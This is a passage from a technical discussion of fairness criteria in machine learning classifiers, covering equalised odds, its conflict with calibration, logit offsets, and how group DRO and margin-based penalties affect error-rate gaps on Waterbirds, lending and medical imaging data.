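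Hardt and colleagues had already defended equalised odds in 2016, arguing that it gives the lender more reason to collect better data about the population with the worst score, because the constraint ties the lender's accuracy to that population. In the example, if B's positives scored as well as A's, the average error would be 15.9%. This improvement would lower the lender's error by 7.5 points without a constraint and by 15 points, twice as much, under equalised odds.

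Hardt and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden of poor predictions from disadvantaged people to the decision maker. The lender bears part of that burden, but so do A's good applicants, who are rejected twice as often until the lender gets better data. The defence is therefore weak when no better data exist, or when the people in A have as much at stake as those in B. It is stronger when the lender could improve its predictions cheaply but has had no reason to do so. Levelling down is also easier to defend when a loss for A is a gain for B, as with a fixed number of university places.

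### The conflict with calibration

A score is calibrated within each attribute value if its predicted probabilities match the observed rates for that value. For example, among applicants with a predicted probability of 70%, 70% of those in A and 70% of those in B are positive. Hardt and colleagues cite a proof by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan that such a score generally doesn't satisfy equalised odds. The true probabilities in the example are calibrated for both A and B, but a 50% threshold for everyone gives B twice the error rate of A.

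When the share of positives differs, the conflict also follows from simple arithmetic. Let π be the share of positives among applicants with a given attribute value. The share of accepted applicants who repay is

π TPR/(π TPR + (1 − π) FPR)

where FPR is the false positive rate. Suppose that equalised odds holds with a true positive rate of 69% and a false positive rate of 31%, and that 50% of A and 20% of B would repay. Then 69% of the accepted applicants from A repay their loans, but only 36% of those from B. Equal shares would satisfy another definition, predictive parity. With different values of π, the classifier can have equalised odds and predictive parity together only if it never accepts a negative or never accepts a positive. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) agrees that randomised decisions leave this conflict in place as long as people's behaviour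 is fixed. It argues that changing what is at stake in the classification can remove the conflict, because people then behave differently.

Adding an offset to a calibrated logit makes it uncalibrated, because the adjusted probability no longer matches how often applicants repay. With the offsets for equal opportunity, an adjusted probability of 50% corresponds to a true probability of 60% for an applicant from A and 43% for one from B. The log-prior group offset can distort probabilities much more. For Waterbirds photographs with a land background, an adjusted probability of 50% corresponds to a true probability of 1.6%.

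Like the class offset, the log-prior group offset gives probabilities that are correct for a different population, here one in which both classes are equally common within each attribute value. But a lender that sets interest rates by risk, or a doctor who tells a patient the chance of disease, needs the probability for the actual population. They can use the unadjusted probability for this and apply the offset only when making the decision. If the offset is in the training loss, adding the log-prior back recovers the unadjusted logit, provided the attribute is known.

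An offset can also improve calibration if all the logits for one attribute value are too low by the same amount, which seemed to be partly true of the Philips mammograms. Comparing predicted and observed frequencies for each attribute value shows whether this is so.

### Does a lower worst-group error narrow the gaps?

If no group's error rate exceeds w, no two groups' rates can differ by more than w. A very low worst-group error therefore ensures that the gaps are small, but reducing a higher worst-group error can either widen or narrow them. For example, if two groups' error rates fall from 30% and 25% to 20% and 5%, the gap between them grows from 5 to 15 percentage points.

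Kini and colleagues studied how margins affect the gap in true positive rates, using a model with normally distributed data and two attribute values, one of which made up 5% of the examples. They used a support vector machine that can require a larger margin for the rare value. With equal margins, the average error was lowest and the gap was largest. Increasing the rare value's margin reduced the gap but raised the average error. At a certain ratio between the two margins, the gap disappeared, although the training did not require equal opportunity. This ratio was larger when there were more features relative to the number of training examples.

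This model is favourable to equal opportunity in two ways. The positives and negatives for each attribute value are mirror images, so when the classes are also equally common, closing the error-rate gap among the positives also closes it among the negatives. The classifier can also improve its score for the rare attribute value by shifting weight between features, whereas in the lending example the score is fixed and only the thresholds can change.

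Kini and colleagues also measured the gaps on Waterbirds. For each type of bird, they took the difference in error rate between the two backgrounds, then averaged the two differences. They call this a measure of equal opportunity, but it is closer to equalised odds because it covers both classes. The table shows the results in percentage points, next to the worst-group error from the same runs.

| Loss | Average gap | Worst-group error |
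|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 25.3 | 31.9 |
| Group offsets | 24.0 | 29.9 |
| Group scale factors | 18.5 | 24.6 |
| Both | 18.1 | 23.3 |
| Group DRO | 16.3 | 24.8 |
| Group DRO, offsets | 16.3 | 25.7 |
| Group DRO, scale factors | 11.7 | 20.1 |
| Group DRO, both | 11.8 | 21.1 |

The two measures mostly fall together. The scale factors account for most of the reduction from 25.3 to 18.1, while offsets alone lower the gap by only 1.3 points, less than the variation between runs. Group DRO has a smaller gap than the combined loss but a slightly higher worst-group error, though the difference in error is within the variation between runs. Two losses can therefore be about equally good for the worst group and still leave different gaps. Both measures depend heavily on the same rare groups in this dataset, so they would probably be less closely related where errors are spread more evenly.

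Medical images provide a test with real differences between people. Kurian and colleagues measured violations of equalised odds by age, race and sex, using the ratio of the lowest to the highest rate:

1 − ½ (lowest TPR/highest TPR + lowest FPR/highest FPR)

The value is 0 if the rates are equal. It would be 0.33 with the best separate cuts in the lending example. Kurian and colleagues trained networks to detect glaucoma in 3,300 retinal images and three findings in 82,282 chest X-rays, and averaged the results over six runs.

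| Data and attribute | Standard training | Group DRO | Penalty on the worst gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina, age | 0.402 | 0.345 | 0.269 |
| Retina, race | 0.398 | 0.352 | 0.249 |
| Retina, sex | 0.261 | 0.271 | 0.161 |
| Chest, age | 0.335 | 0.201 | 0.153 |
| Chest, race | 0.316 | 0.226 | 0.174 |
| Chest, sex | 0.112 | 0.062 | 0.054 |

Group DRO minimizes only the worst group's loss, but it narrowed five of the six gaps. The sixth widened by less than the standard error. The last column shows Kurian and colleagues' method. In each training batch, it finds the attribute value whose positives get the lowest average probability and the one whose negatives get the highest. It then adds a penalty if the lowest-scoring of those positives fail to outscore all the negatives, or if the highest-scoring of those negatives outscore any positives. This method produced smaller gaps than group DRO in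 every row, although some of the differences on the chest X-rays are within the noise. The AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks patients, fell by less than 0.01 on both datasets.

The penalty narrows the gaps by improving the ranking of patients for whom the model performs worst, so it doesn't have to make anyone else's results worse. Sulaiman, Mahmoud and Roy (2025), in *Advancing Equal Opportunity Fairness and Group Robustness through Group-Level Cost-Sensitive Deep Learning*, use a similar idea, training a network to score every positive above every negative by a margin, both overall and within each attribute value. They report that equal opportunity and worst-group accuracy improved together on two face photo datasets and on CivilComments, and they describe this as a fundamental synergy between fairness and robustness.

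That description is too general. Their constraints require better separation of the classes. A network that met them fully on new data could achieve zero error for everyone, which would both satisfy equal opportunity and minimise worst-group error. When the scores can't improve, as in the lending example, the most accurate cuts for equal opportunity raise the worst-group error from 31% to 42%, and the only cuts that keep it at 31% do so by rejecting more of A's good applicants. An offset applied after training only moves the cuts, so the trade-off fully applies. An offset in the training loss can avoid the trade-off only if it also changes which features the network learns.
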